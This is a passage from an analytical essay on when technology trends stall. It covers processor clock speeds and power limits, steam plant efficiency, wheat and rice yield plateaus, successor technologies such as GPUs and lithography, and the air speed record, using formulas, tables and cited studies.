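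Intel's record probably encouraged Gelsinger to aim high. In 1989 the company forecast that the microprocessor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors but ran at up to 1.5 GHz, six times the forecast speed. Gelsinger called the old forecast a clear underestimate. His new forecast of 20 to 30 GHz still allowed for some slowing, since it implied a 13- to 20-fold rise from 1.5 GHz, compared with a 50-fold rise in the previous decade.

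An engineer who was certain of the power limit could also have been wrong about which trend would stall, because designers had two ways to stay within it. At a fixed voltage, power density is proportional to the number of transistors switching in a given area, multiplied by the capacitance of each (C) and the clock frequency (f). Each new generation lowers C by a factor of 1.4. Designers could therefore make the clock 1.4 times faster, or keep the clock where it was and switch 1.4 times as many transistors in the same area. They mostly did the second, and computing kept improving through parallel work.

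The roadmap forecasters made the same mistake for longer. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest on-chip clock would reach 4.0 GHz in 2004, which was close, then 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. According to Gropp, in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, the 2006 edition still implied 20 GHz by 2012, with growth of almost 18% a year. The 2007 edition cut the growth rate to about 8%, and in 2012 the forecasters cut it again, to 4.3%. Earlier editions had mentioned heat as a reason not to split the work into ever shorter steps, but the 2007 edition was the first to list maximum allowable power as a separate limit on frequency, three years after clock speeds had stopped rising.

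In the roadmap's defense, its frequency figures before 2006 were reasonable estimates of how fast transistors could switch. They came from the speed of a chain of 12 simple switching circuits, though processors could no longer practically run that fast. The figures were also targets as much as forecasts. In the 2001 edition, the contributors explain that the main tables reflect a strategy of keeping up the industry's historical pace and balance the caution of the technical groups, and they warn that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain. That warning was fair, but a target that nobody knows how to reach is a poor basis for planning software or data centres.

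### Would someone find a way round?

Chip engineers knew about leakage and heat long before either became critical. They were much less certain whether someone would find a workaround, and a forecast of clock speed depended on that.

They had historical grounds for optimism. In the 1980s most chips used a design called nMOS, which draws current even when it isn't switching, and their power rose from about one watt to over ten. By Gelsinger's account, clock speed growth flattened in the mid-1980s. The industry then moved to CMOS, which draws power mainly when it switches and needed about a tenth as much. Clock speed went on to grow faster than at any other time in its history, so an engineer who had treated the plateau as permanent would have been wrong. In correspondence years after the 2004 stall, Dennard remarked that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

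Engineers solved two of the three power problems. They invented CMOS in 1963, roughly twenty years before the industry needed it, and work on high-κ insulators began in the mid-1990s, about a decade before the first products. For subthreshold leakage, nobody had a comparable replacement technology. Jan Rabaey wrote in his 1995 textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* that power was becoming a dominant concern in CMOS as well, and that this time no new technology seemed to be around the corner. This was perhaps the most useful of the warnings because it addressed both the limit and the lack of a workaround.

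Whether a replacement already works in a laboratory seems a better test than whether a limit exists, but only three cases support this, and the answer isn't always clear at the time. The 2001 roadmap listed new transistor shapes, including the FinFET, as possible by about 2007. These shapes give the gate better control and reduce leakage, but they still need at least the thermal minimum of about 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current at room temperature. An engineer had to know the most a proposed fix could achieve, as well as whether it was on the way.

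### Steam power plants

The theoretical bound on a steam plant's efficiency is much older. Sadi Carnot established in 1824 that the temperatures between which a heat engine works set its maximum efficiency. In modern form the bound is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 1,000°F (811 kelvin) and cooling water at about 300 kelvin give a maximum of 63%. A real steam cycle has a lower ceiling, because the boiler adds much of its heat while the water is still far below its final temperature.

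The average American power plant reached a thermal efficiency of only about a third, roughly half of Carnot's bound. The last plateau that AI Impacts found in Sahal's data began in 1960, when the bound was already 136 years old, and nobody could have used the bound to predict when the stall would begin.

Hotter steam was the obvious way to make power plants more efficient. Philadelphia Electric tried it at Eddystone 1, which entered service around 1960 and was designed for steam at 1,200°F and 5,000 pounds per square inch. Those conditions damaged the plant's thick metal parts, and the operators later lowered them to about 1,130°F and 4,700 pounds. The historian Richard Hirsh, in *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989), describes a barrier that was partly metallurgical and partly economic. The alloys that could withstand hotter steam were expensive,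 the most advanced plants broke down too often, and cheap fuel made the savings small. Utilities went back to cooler, more reliable designs. Plants in Europe and Japan later used better steels to surpass Eddystone's efficiency, so the limit of the 1960s came from the materials available then.

### What made the limits calculable

An appendix by the engineer James Meindl in the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* sorts the limits on low-power chips into five levels: fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. The fundamental limits are the easiest to calculate, but they stopped neither clock speed nor steam efficiency. In 2004 transistors still used far more energy per switch than the thermodynamic minimum for a computing step, and in 1960 steam plants were still far below Carnot's bound on efficiency. Clock speed stalled because transistors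 leak current and computers can cheaply remove only so much heat. Steam efficiency stalled because of the limits of steel and the cost of repairs.

The limit on clock speed was still calculable, because P = CV²f related clock speed to heat, and the leakage rate depended on temperature, not on engineering skill. Borkar projected that power would grow from 100 watts to 2,000 in eleven years, or about 31% a year. He thought 200 watts was practical for a large chip, and at that rate a leading processor would have passed 200 watts around 2002. Clock speeds stalled two years later, with a processor that used 115 watts. His figures were therefore good enough to show, five years ahead, that some trend had to change early in the decade.

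Utilities in 1950 could not make an equivalent calculation. How long a steel pipe lasts under very hot steam depends on the alloy, the welds and how often the plant starts and stops. Engineers learned much of this by running plants like Eddystone and seeing which parts failed.

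## Are cereal yields approaching a biological ceiling?

Wheat yields in northwest Europe rose by about 120 kilograms per hectare each year from 1961 to the mid-1990s. They then levelled off at about 7.4 tonnes per hectare, according to *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* (Silva, Rijk and colleagues, 2026). *Wheat in 2025* (Shewry, 2025) gives average yields for 2019–2023 of 8.1 tonnes per hectare in the United Kingdom, 7.5 in Germany and 7.1 in France, each within 0.2 tonnes of the level at which that country's yields stopped rising in the late 1990s.

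Agronomists call this kind of stall a yield plateau. To explain one, they compare farm yields with the yield potential, which is what a crop variety would produce in a given climate with ample water and nutrients and no losses to weeds, pests or disease. For unirrigated crops, they usually lower the potential to account for actual rainfall. The yield gap is the difference between this potential and farm yields.

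### From sunlight to grain

The potential yield of a crop is

Y = S · i · e · h / E

where S is the solar energy that reaches the field during the season, i is the share the leaves intercept, e is the share of the intercepted energy that the plant stores as biomass, and h is the share of the biomass that ends up in the grain. E is the energy in a kilogram of dry biomass, about 17.5 megajoules.

Silva and colleagues simulated wheat in Flevoland, a Dutch province with very productive soil, and found an average potential yield of 11.4 tonnes per hectare. Their simulated yields stop responding to more light above a seasonal total of 2,600 megajoules per square metre. Suppose a field receives that much light, and the crop intercepts 80% of it and puts 50% of its mass into grain, which are typical values. To reach the potential yield, the crop must then store about 1.6% of the light energy it intercepts.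 Plant physiologists put the theoretical limit for plants with wheat's type of photosynthesis at about 4.6%, and the best such crops have reached about 2.4% over a whole season. The grain's share of the plant's mass can't rise much above 60%, because the plant needs stems and leaves.

| Case | Light stored (e) | Share in grain (h) | Yield, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated potential in Flevoland | 1.6% | 50% | 11 |
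| Best efficiency seen over a season | 2.4% | 60% | 20 |
| Theoretical limit | 4.6% | 60% | 39 |

These figures are rough, but Flevoland's farmers harvested 8.5 tonnes per hectare, less than a quarter of the theoretical limit. Shewry puts the best British yields at about 16 tonnes. The limit set by photosynthesis is real, like Carnot's bound on steam plants, but it is much too distant to explain why yields stopped rising in the 1990s.

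The formula helps to explain why some earlier gains were hard to repeat. Short-stemmed wheat and rice put a larger share of their biomass into grain, and fertilised crops grew denser leaves that caught a larger share of the light. Both shares have a maximum, and good crops are now fairly close to it. Further growth in potential has to come mainly from a longer growing period or better conversion of light, both of which breeders find harder to change.

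### Why farmers stop short of the potential

A skilled grower with irrigation and the best available methods typically reaches about 80% of yield potential, according to Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022) in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*. *Breeding progress of grain and forage maize in long-term variety trials* cites several similar estimates, which put the smallest gap that makes economic sense at roughly 15% to 25% of trial yields. Some food projections include this limit. For example, *Prospects for cereal self-sufficiency in sub-Saharan Africa* caps farm yields at 80% of potential.

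To reach 100% of a crop's potential yield, a farmer has to get the sowing date, plant density, nutrients, drainage, weed control and disease control right in the same season. If a shortfall in each of these six reduces the yield by only 3.5%, the crop reaches 0.965⁶, or about 81%, of its potential. Removing the last small losses takes money and labour, which the farmer has to commit before knowing the season's weather. Cereals therefore have an economic ceiling below the biological one. It rises when grain is expensive, when fertiliser is cheap, or when breeders raise the potential yield.

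### How much of the world's grain is on a plateau?

Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013), in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, fitted six kinds of curve to rice, wheat and maize yields from 1965 to 2010. The data covered 36 combinations of crop and region, which accounted for 70% of world output of the three cereals.

| Curve | Example |
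|---|---|
| Straight line | Rice in India |
| Line that breaks to a faster or slower rate | Rice in Bangladesh (faster), maize in China (slower) |
| Rising line, then a plateau | Wheat in France, rice in China |
| Flat at first, then a rising line | Rice in Vietnam |
| Curve that bends gradually into a plateau | No case in the final selection |
| Constant percentage growth | Maize in the United States, about as good as a straight line |

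Fourteen of the 36 cases ended in a plateau. They included wheat in India and in five countries of northwest Europe, rice in China, South Korea and California, and maize in France and Italy. The places with plateaus produced 33% of the world's rice, 27% of its wheat and 5% of its maize, or 21% of the three crops together. Another 10% came from places where yield growth had slowed abruptly.

A plateau alone doesn't show that a crop is near its biological ceiling. Maize yields in East Africa also plateaued, at a very low level, for lack of fertiliser, roads and credit. Grassini and colleagues also report that no region returned to its previous growth rate after a statistically significant plateau, but their method could hardly have detected a recovery. Their curves allow only one break, so a yield that rose, paused and rose again would not fit a curve that ends in a plateau.

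Local census records for 1961 to 2008 suggest that stagnation was more widespread, with yields no longer rising on 37% of the world's wheat area and 35% of its rice area. Grassini and colleagues distrust these estimates because they rely partly on fitting cubic curves to the yield data, and such curves have no biological justification.

Even with good data, a plateau takes years to confirm. Grassini and colleagues needed between 4 and 18 years of flat yields, and about eight in places with steady weather. *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* reports a statistically significant plateau in German wheat yields from 1999, but just two more harvests, those of 2013 and 2014, made it insignificant. The average German wheat yield in 2019–2023 was still no higher than the old plateau.

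### A straight line is a falling percentage

Unlike most of the technologies in earlier sections, crop yields tend to grow by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If the yield is y = a + bt, its percentage growth rate is b/y, which falls as y rises. Indian rice yields rose by about 45 kilograms per hectare every year. That gain fell from 2.9% of the yield in 1970 to 1.3% in 2010, even though the linear trend had continued.

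Percentage growth also fell in northwest European wheat before its yields stalled. Working back from the plateau, yields were about 3.3 tonnes per hectare in 1961, so an annual gain of 120 kilograms was 3.6%. By the mid-1990s the same gain was 1.6%. The percentage fell for Indian rice too, but its yields kept rising at the same pace, so the decline was not a reliable warning of a stall.

Forecasters who assume constant percentage growth make the opposite mistake and overestimate future yields. Grassini and colleagues describe a projection that Californian rice yields would grow by 1.4% a year from 2010 and reach about 15 tonnes per hectare in 2050, although yields had been flat at around 9 tonnes since 1990. A widely publicised goal of 20 tonnes per hectare for American maize by 2030 required gains of 506 kilograms per hectare a year, compared with a historical average of 114.

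### The view from 1990

The tools for a better forecast already existed in 1990. According to *Application of crop growth models in crop yield assessment*, the International Rice Research Institute introduced the concept of the yield gap in 1974. The Netherlands also had official trials in which researchers grew new wheat varieties with plenty of fertiliser and disease control, so the results are a reasonable estimate of yield potential.

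Silva and colleagues report that these trials yielded about 8 tonnes in 1972 and that breeding then added 83 to 98 kilograms a year. Yields on Dutch farms rose by 130 kilograms a year until 1997.

| Year | Trial yield, tonnes | Farm yield, tonnes | Farm as share of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 68% |
| 1990 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 81% |
| 1997 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 85% |
| 2016 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 73% |

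An observer in 1990 could have seen that farm yields were catching up with trial yields and were already in the range where they usually level off. They could not keep rising faster than the potential yield for much longer. If they had stayed at about 80% of the potential yield, their growth would have dropped from 130 to about 70 kilograms per hectare a year, and Dutch farms would have harvested about 9.6 tonnes per hectare in 2016.

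They harvested 8.7. The gap was a good warning of a slowdown but not of a complete stop, and the observer would have had noisier data than this table, which uses rates calculated decades later. The national average also hides regional differences. In two of the three Dutch regions that Silva and colleagues studied, farm yields kept rising by 52 to 55 kilograms a year, roughly what the 1990 reasoning implies, while in the southwest they rose by only 9.

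Nobody seems to have forecast the stall in European wheat yields before it happened. Daniel Calderini and Gustavo Slafer gave an early warning in 1998, when they reported that French yields had not risen since 1990, but the stall in France dates from about 1996, two years before their report.

### Why did yields stop instead of slowing?

Wheat breeding kept making progress while yields stagnated. *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?* (Brisson and colleagues, 2010) combined French statistics, field trials and climate models, and found that genetic progress had not declined. *A study of genetic progress due to selection reveals a negative effect* reports the same result from two long series of French trials, where newer varieties kept gaining 65 to 137 kilograms per hectare a year after adjustment for good and bad years.

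But before that correction, yields in the French trials had stagnated as they had on farms. This is the best evidence that climate was a cause in France, because poor farm management would not have held back well-tended trial plots. Brisson and colleagues blame heat during grain filling and drought during stem growth, which from 1990 partly cancelled the gains from breeding. They can't rule out that changes in farming also contributed after 2000. French growers planted more oilseed rape and fewer legumes, which leave nitrogen in the soil for the next crop. To a lesser extent, they also cut back on nitrogen fertiliser.

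Dutch evidence suggests that changes in the climate have instead raised wheat's yield potential. Silva and colleagues estimate that between 1994 and 2016 breeding raised the potential by 74 to 84 kilograms a year and that changes in the climate, mostly the extra carbon dioxide, added another 26 to 60. They attribute the shortfall on farms, 67 to 114 kilograms a year, to management. The two results may both be correct, since Dutch wheat has cooler summers and its roots can reach groundwater. But crop models simulate extreme weather badly, and the management figure is what remains after the other two estimates, so it includes any errors in them.

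Their data on 141 harvests from individual fields in Flevoland are more direct. Lack of water reduced yields by about 2% of their potential, lack of nitrogen by about 5%, and everything else by 20%. Stricter nitrogen rules therefore can't explain most of the Dutch gap. Shewry names limits on farm chemicals, chiefly nitrogen, as the main constraint in many systems, but his review doesn't measure how much each cause contributes, so the measurements deserve more weight for Flevoland.

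Nobody has split the remaining 20% between crop rotation and prices, and the two are hard to separate because Dutch farmers plan the rotation around potatoes and other root crops, which earn them more. Wheat is then sown late, in soil compacted by heavy harvesting machines, and gets less attention when labour is short. Stanford University's *European grain yield stagnation related to climate change* adds that the European Union no longer ties farm subsidies to output, which lowers the reward for an extra tonne. If this account is right, what the Dutch study calls suboptimal management may be a sensible choice by farmers, and the economic ceiling for wheat fell as a share of its potential while the biological ceiling kept rising.

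### Does a small yield gap predict a stall?

Irrigated maize yields in Nebraska have risen despite an apparent plateau. Grassini and colleagues noted that yields in the irrigated western Corn Belt showed no significant growth from 2002 to 2011, and an earlier analysis by Grassini had found farms there at about 80% of their yield potential. Rizzo and colleagues later examined records from about 3,000 fields a year in three Nebraska districts between 2005 and 2018. Yields averaged 13.2 tonnes per hectare, or 84% of the 15.7-tonne potential, and were still rising by about 186 kilograms per hectare a year.

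Favourable weather, mainly cooler and longer periods of grain filling, supplied 48% of that gain. Better farming, especially more nitrogen and denser planting, supplied 39%, and improved genetics only 13%. The plateau warning was wrong for those years, but without the favourable weather, growth would have been about 97 kilograms a year. The figure for genetics is also a remainder, and *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* reports a much larger role for breeding in Europe, where the gain from newer maize hybrids equalled 75% of the rise in farm yields. Rizzo and colleagues object that trials of this kind overstate the advantage of new hybrids, because breeders selected the old ones for the conditions of their own time.

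*Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk* (Gerber, Ray and colleagues, 2024) is the widest test, mapping yield gaps for ten crops from 1975 to 2010. It measures the gap against attainable yield, the 95th percentile of what farmers achieve anywhere in similar climate and soil. For every crop except oil palm, yields were 1.8 to 3.8 times as likely to stagnate between 2000 and 2012 where the gap had narrowed significantly between 1986 and 2000. The result held among the places with the fastest yield growth, so it is unlikely that fast growth was simply slowing to a normal rate. How fast the gap closed predicted stagnation better than the gap's size or the local yield history did. This fits the Dutch figures, in which farms closed 13 percentage points of the gap in the 18 years before 1990.

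The attainable yields are less certain. Couedel, Lollato and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical approaches are inadequate for accurate estimation of yield potential and gaps*, compared a crop model that uses local weather and soil with four statistical methods that infer the ceiling from the best farm yields. According to IANR News (2025), the statistical estimates of production potential differed almost twofold between methods. Grassini, one of the critics, has long favoured crop models, but the spread between methods is a problem regardless of his preference. An error in the level of the ceiling matters less to the analysis by Gerber and colleagues, which relies on how the gap changes over time.

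They classify 84% of the world's rice area, 56% of its wheat area and 25% of its maize area as under "ceiling pressure", meaning that the yield gap is closing or the attainable yield has stopped rising. If trends from around 2000 to 2010 continue, the gap will close by 2030 on land that produces 51% of Bangladesh's rice and 34% of Vietnam's. This forecast can soon be checked against harvest data.

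## Can a successor technology carry a trend past a stall?

Buyers of computing, lighting or transport can often switch to a different technology, so an aggregate trend may continue after a component trend has stalled. Wheat growers on a yield plateau can do little except wait for better wheat. In the standard account of such switches, which the consultant Richard Foster popularised in 1986, each technology follows an S-curve, and as the old one flattens, a new one that started out worse overtakes it.

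The futurist Ray Kurzweil applied a similar idea to computing. According to the blog post *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007), he extended Moore's law back from integrated circuits to vacuum tubes, relays and electromechanical machines, and saw the rate of advance rising. Another blog post, *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), describes the transistor as one S-curve within a longer trend that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed.

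### The long computing series

Measurements of computer performance over a century and a half by the economist William Nordhaus contradict the claim about the wars. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) found that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, while computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. A later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, puts the total gain since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used. Computing's rapid trend is therefore about as old as the electronic computer, which improved much faster than the mechanical calculators before it.

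*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analyses six series, which measure the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without cost. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. In all six series the doubling time shortened, and the researchers could reject exponential growth at a constant rate. One curve that fits the data reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so they question whether the trends can last. Two exponentials joined at a break fit about as well.

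### What staggered S-curves add up to

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's preprint, the one that fitted a sigmoid to AI time horizons, contains a theorem about this kind of growth. The theorem covers a product of k logistic curves with inflection points α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

Time x is in units that make each curve's early growth rate equal to 1. The growth rate of a product of curves is the sum of the curves' growth rates. Each curve contributes about 1 long before its inflection point, one half at that point, and almost nothing long after it. The product's growth rate at any moment is therefore roughly the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection points.

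Take three curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Growth rate | Level (share of ceiling) | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.000001% | |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.03% | 19,000-fold |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 400-fold |
| 14 | 0.1 | 88% | 8-fold |

Ge and colleagues describe progress as continuing "exponentially until the final inflection point", but with a base that shrinks as components level off. On a logarithmic chart, the curve for total progress therefore keeps flattening. The growth rate stays constant only if a new component starts to contribute each time an old one levels off.

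Suppose that each new technology eventually improves the total tenfold and that one arrives every ten years. Average growth is then 26% a year. If the next one arrives five years late, the average over those fifteen years drops to 17%. Steady overall growth therefore depends on successors arriving regularly, which the shape of the individual curves can't guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the components multiply one another's effects, as Ge and colleagues assume reasoning training multiplies a base AI model's ability. Vacuum tubes and transistors don't combine this way, because a computer uses one or the other and the aggregate trend follows whichever is better.

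### Do real technologies follow S-curves?

Sood and Tellis, two marketing scholars, tested the standard account in a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance mostly improved in irregular steps, with long flat periods followed by sharp improvements. The performance paths of rival technologies could cross several times or never, and many new technologies did not follow the expected pattern of starting below the old one, crossing it once and finishing above it.

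In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and regained the lead. Someone who took the flat period for the top of an S-curve would have wrongly predicted that gas discharge would not recover.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model based on this pattern of irregular steps, called Step And Wait, and compares it with alternatives that include Moore's law. Even if individual technologies improve in irregular steps, their aggregate trend can still be smooth if the steps come at different times.

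### Computing after 2004

When clock speed stalled in 2004 and chip designers turned to parallel hardware, one successor, the graphics processor, was already on sale. Graphics processors have large numbers of small arithmetic units and were used to draw images for video games. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other calculations.

| | Pentium 4 (2004) | GeForce RTX 4090 (2022) |
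|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.8 GHz | 2.5 GHz |
| Peak arithmetic, operations per second | 15 billion | 83 trillion |
| Launch price | $637 | $1,599 |
| Power | 115 watts | 450 watts |

Peak arithmetic per dollar rose about 2,200-fold in eighteen years, or about 53% a year, before adjusting for inflation. That is close to the average Nordhaus found for 1940 to 2001, but it overstates progress because it compares a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor. Graphics processors were already faster at this kind of arithmetic in 2004, so part of the gain comes from a one-time switch between types of chip.

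Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, support the general picture. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly once they accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing. The decline did not slow until the mid-2010s.

Parallel hardware helps only with work that a program can split up. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence, n processors speed up the program by a factor of

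1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which engineers call Amdahl's law. With s = 5%, the factor never exceeds 20, however many processors the buyer adds. John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture puts the growth of single-processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011 and only 3.5% from 2015 to 2018. Buyers whose programs run one step at a time therefore did face something close to a stall, about a decade after clock speed stopped rising. Graphics processors carried the trend for video games, scientific simulation and AI, where the work divides easily.

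### The limits of optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The smallest feature they can print is

R = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's size, and k₁ is a factor that depends mainly on the mask, the resist and the control of the process. This is a real case of components that multiply.

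Experts have been announcing the end of optical lithography since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, a working paper that she published as an article in 1995, reconstructed their reasoning from interviews with more than a hundred people. They took k₁ to be about 1.0, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 240 nanometres. The formula then gives a limit of 1,440 nanometres, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre source the "i-line", a name that normally refers to light of 365 nanometres.)

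The limit on the aperture came partly from what chipmakers wanted. A wider lens prints finer detail but has a smaller depth of focus, the range of heights at which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂ · λ / NA², with k₂ ≈ 0.5

In the early 1980s, chipmakers required a depth of focus three times the resolution, which gives a numerical aperture of NA = k₂/(3k₁), or about 0.167. The leading machines of the time also used mirrors, which are hard to build with larger apertures. So the supposed physical limit depended on manufacturers' preferred depth of focus and on one machine design.

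Both changed within a decade. Machines with glass lenses replaced those with mirrors, and Nikon and Canon entered the market with much better lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the resolution, which allowed apertures of 0.5. Better resists and process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research. With the aperture and k₁ both at 0.5, the same 240-nanometre light prints 240-nanometre features, a sixth of the announced limit.

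When Henderson wrote, experts put the new limit of optical lithography at about 200 nanometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again, because engineers moved to light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and, from the mid-2000s, filled the gap between lens and wafer with water, which allowed a numerical aperture of 1.35.

| | k₁ | Wavelength, nm | NA | Smallest feature, nm |
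|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit announced in 1977 | 1.0 | 240 | 0.167 | 1,440 |
| Research settings, about 1990 | 0.5 | 240 | 0.5 | 240 |
| 193 nm light through water | 0.27 | 193 | 1.35 | 39 |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 0.32 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 13 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, larger aperture | 0.33 | 13.5 | 0.55 | 8 |

Between 1,440 and 39 nanometres, the wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.2, the aperture for a factor of 8 and k₁ for almost 4. Experts had thought they understood the wavelength limit best, and they were roughly right about it for decades, but most of the improvement came from the aperture and k₁, which they had treated as nearly fixed.

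Extreme ultraviolet light finally cut the wavelength by a large amount. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum, and they produce the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Research began in the mid-1980s. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, three of the largest chipmakers, agreed to help fund development at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. Samsung and TSMC began mass production with the machines in 2018 and 2019. The stall first predicted in 1977 never happened.

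Henderson also points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians would have concluded that optical lithography had reached a predictable physical limit. IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. If chipmakers had given up on lenses and put all their money into X-rays, the forecast of a limit might have been self-fulfilling.

### Waiting for the rest of the system

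X-ray machines that could print fine features existed by 1978, and at least one company was already using electron beams in production. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, explain why neither took over. A lithography machine is useful only with suitable masks and resists, so a better machine may go unused for years until they are available. Meanwhile, the old technology may keep improving.

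Adner and Kapoor studied all ten generations of semiconductor lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009, defining a generation by its design and the wavelength it uses. At launch, every new generation could print finer features than the dominant one. They measured the pace of substitution by counting the years until the new generation's annual market share passed that of the old one.

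| Masks and resists for the new technology | Room to improve the old one | New generations | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little | Proximity, projection, g-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| Ready | Much | i-line | 7 years |
| Not ready | Much | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | Over 11 years on average; 157 nm never took off |
| Not ready | Little | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |

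Progress continues in three of the table's four situations, through either the old technology or the new one. Adner and Kapoor warn of stagnation only when the new technology isn't ready and the old one has little room left to improve. Lithography kept advancing even in that situation, because the g-line machines of the late 1970s could use existing masks and resists, and they overtook the projection machines before X-rays or electron beams were ready.

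How far an existing technology can improve depends partly on how much research money it gets. In 1991 the American chip industry's roadmap listed 250 nanometres as the smallest feature that 248-nanometre light could print. When the next generation of machines fell behind schedule, companies moved research money back to the older ones, and the roadmap's estimate of the limit fell to 150 nanometres in 1997 and 130 in 1999. Chipmakers reached 130 in 2001.

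Adner and Kapoor's explanation fits all ten cases fairly well, but they measured both of its factors with hindsight. They judged the old technology's room for improvement by how much it later improved, and the readiness of masks and resists by counting trade-journal articles about problems with them, including articles from the first years after a machine went on sale. A forecaster can't use either measure. Interviews with experts can partly replace them, though experts in this industry had been wrong about lenses for years.

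The framework is more useful for ruling out an early takeover, because a successor can't work until the slowest part of its system is ready. In Adner and Kapoor's example, fuel-cell cars can't replace petrol cars until drivers have somewhere to buy hydrogen, however good the fuel cells become.

### The air speed record

In the early 1950s the US Air Force plotted technological trends to decide what kinds of aircraft to fund, according to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Jets had recently taken aircraft past the speed limits of propellers, which lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The record for piston aircraft had stood at 469 miles per hour since 1939 when a jet, the Gloster Meteor, reached 606 in 1945. By 1965 the record was 2,070, a growth rate of about 6% a year over those 20 years.

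The speed record has risen only once since then, in July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 2,193 miles per hour. That record still stood in October 2026. Growth at the old rate would have taken the record past orbital speed, about 17,500 miles per hour, around 2010.

Engineers had known about one obstacle since at least the mid-1950s, when they were writing about a "thermal barrier". Air that comes to rest against an aircraft heats up to a temperature of

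T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, T is about 217 kelvin. At the SR-71's record speed, roughly Mach 3.3, the air reaches about 420°C, and at Mach 6 it reaches about 1,500°C. The warning was early and the physics was correct, but the record almost doubled after 1956.

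Faster aircraft already existed. The X-15 rocket plane carried a pilot at 4,520 miles per hour in 1967, but that speed doesn't count for the record because a bomber carried the plane into the air. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about Mach 9.6 with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air, but the engine ran for only about ten seconds. Turning either into a practical aircraft would have cost a great deal, and no government or airline paid for it.

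Military buyers had other ways to get what speed had given them. Ballistic missiles delivered warheads at around 15,000 miles per hour, and satellites took over much of the photography. The speed record is a component trend here because it excludes the machines that now perform these military functions. Airline passengers had no such replacement and travel no faster than they did in the 1960s.

### When to expect a successor

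These cases suggest three conditions for a successor to carry a trend past a stall. The successor should already work in its buyers' hands, together with everything it depends on. Graphics processors met this condition in 2004, while X-ray lithography and scramjets worked only as machines, without everything they needed for practical use. Someone also has to pay for years of development, as chipmakers did for extreme ultraviolet light. Buyers must also still want more of the same function, as they did with computing but mostly did not with flight speed.

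A missing successor doesn't guarantee a stall, since optical lithography kept improving for decades while its intended replacements failed. The forecaster also has to estimate how much the old technology can still improve, and the limits announced in 1977 and 1994 were poor guides to that.

The conditions come from the same few cases they explain, and well-known examples of succession are mostly trends that survived. A fair test would list the functions people cared about at some past date, such as 1950, and follow them all, which the computing series don't do. Nagy and colleagues also keep only data points that set a new record, so a function that stops improving adds no further points. Under the same rule, a series for air speed would end in 1976, and a curve fitted to it would include no data from the fifty years since.

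## What happens when buyers stop valuing further improvement?

The air speed record has stood since 1976 partly because nobody would pay to beat it. Buyers can also end a trend in ordinary products, long before engineers reach a physical limit. Once a product reaches performance overshoot, its makers earn little by improving a quality buyers already have enough of, and have better reasons to work on size, weight or price.

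The best-known account of overshoot comes from Clayton Christensen's research on computer disk drives. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) describes how the leading makers developed the components that their biggest customers needed and ignored a series of emerging markets. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) generalized this into a theory of "disruptive" technologies, in which an inferior product starts in a small market and later takes over the main one.

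### Two trajectories

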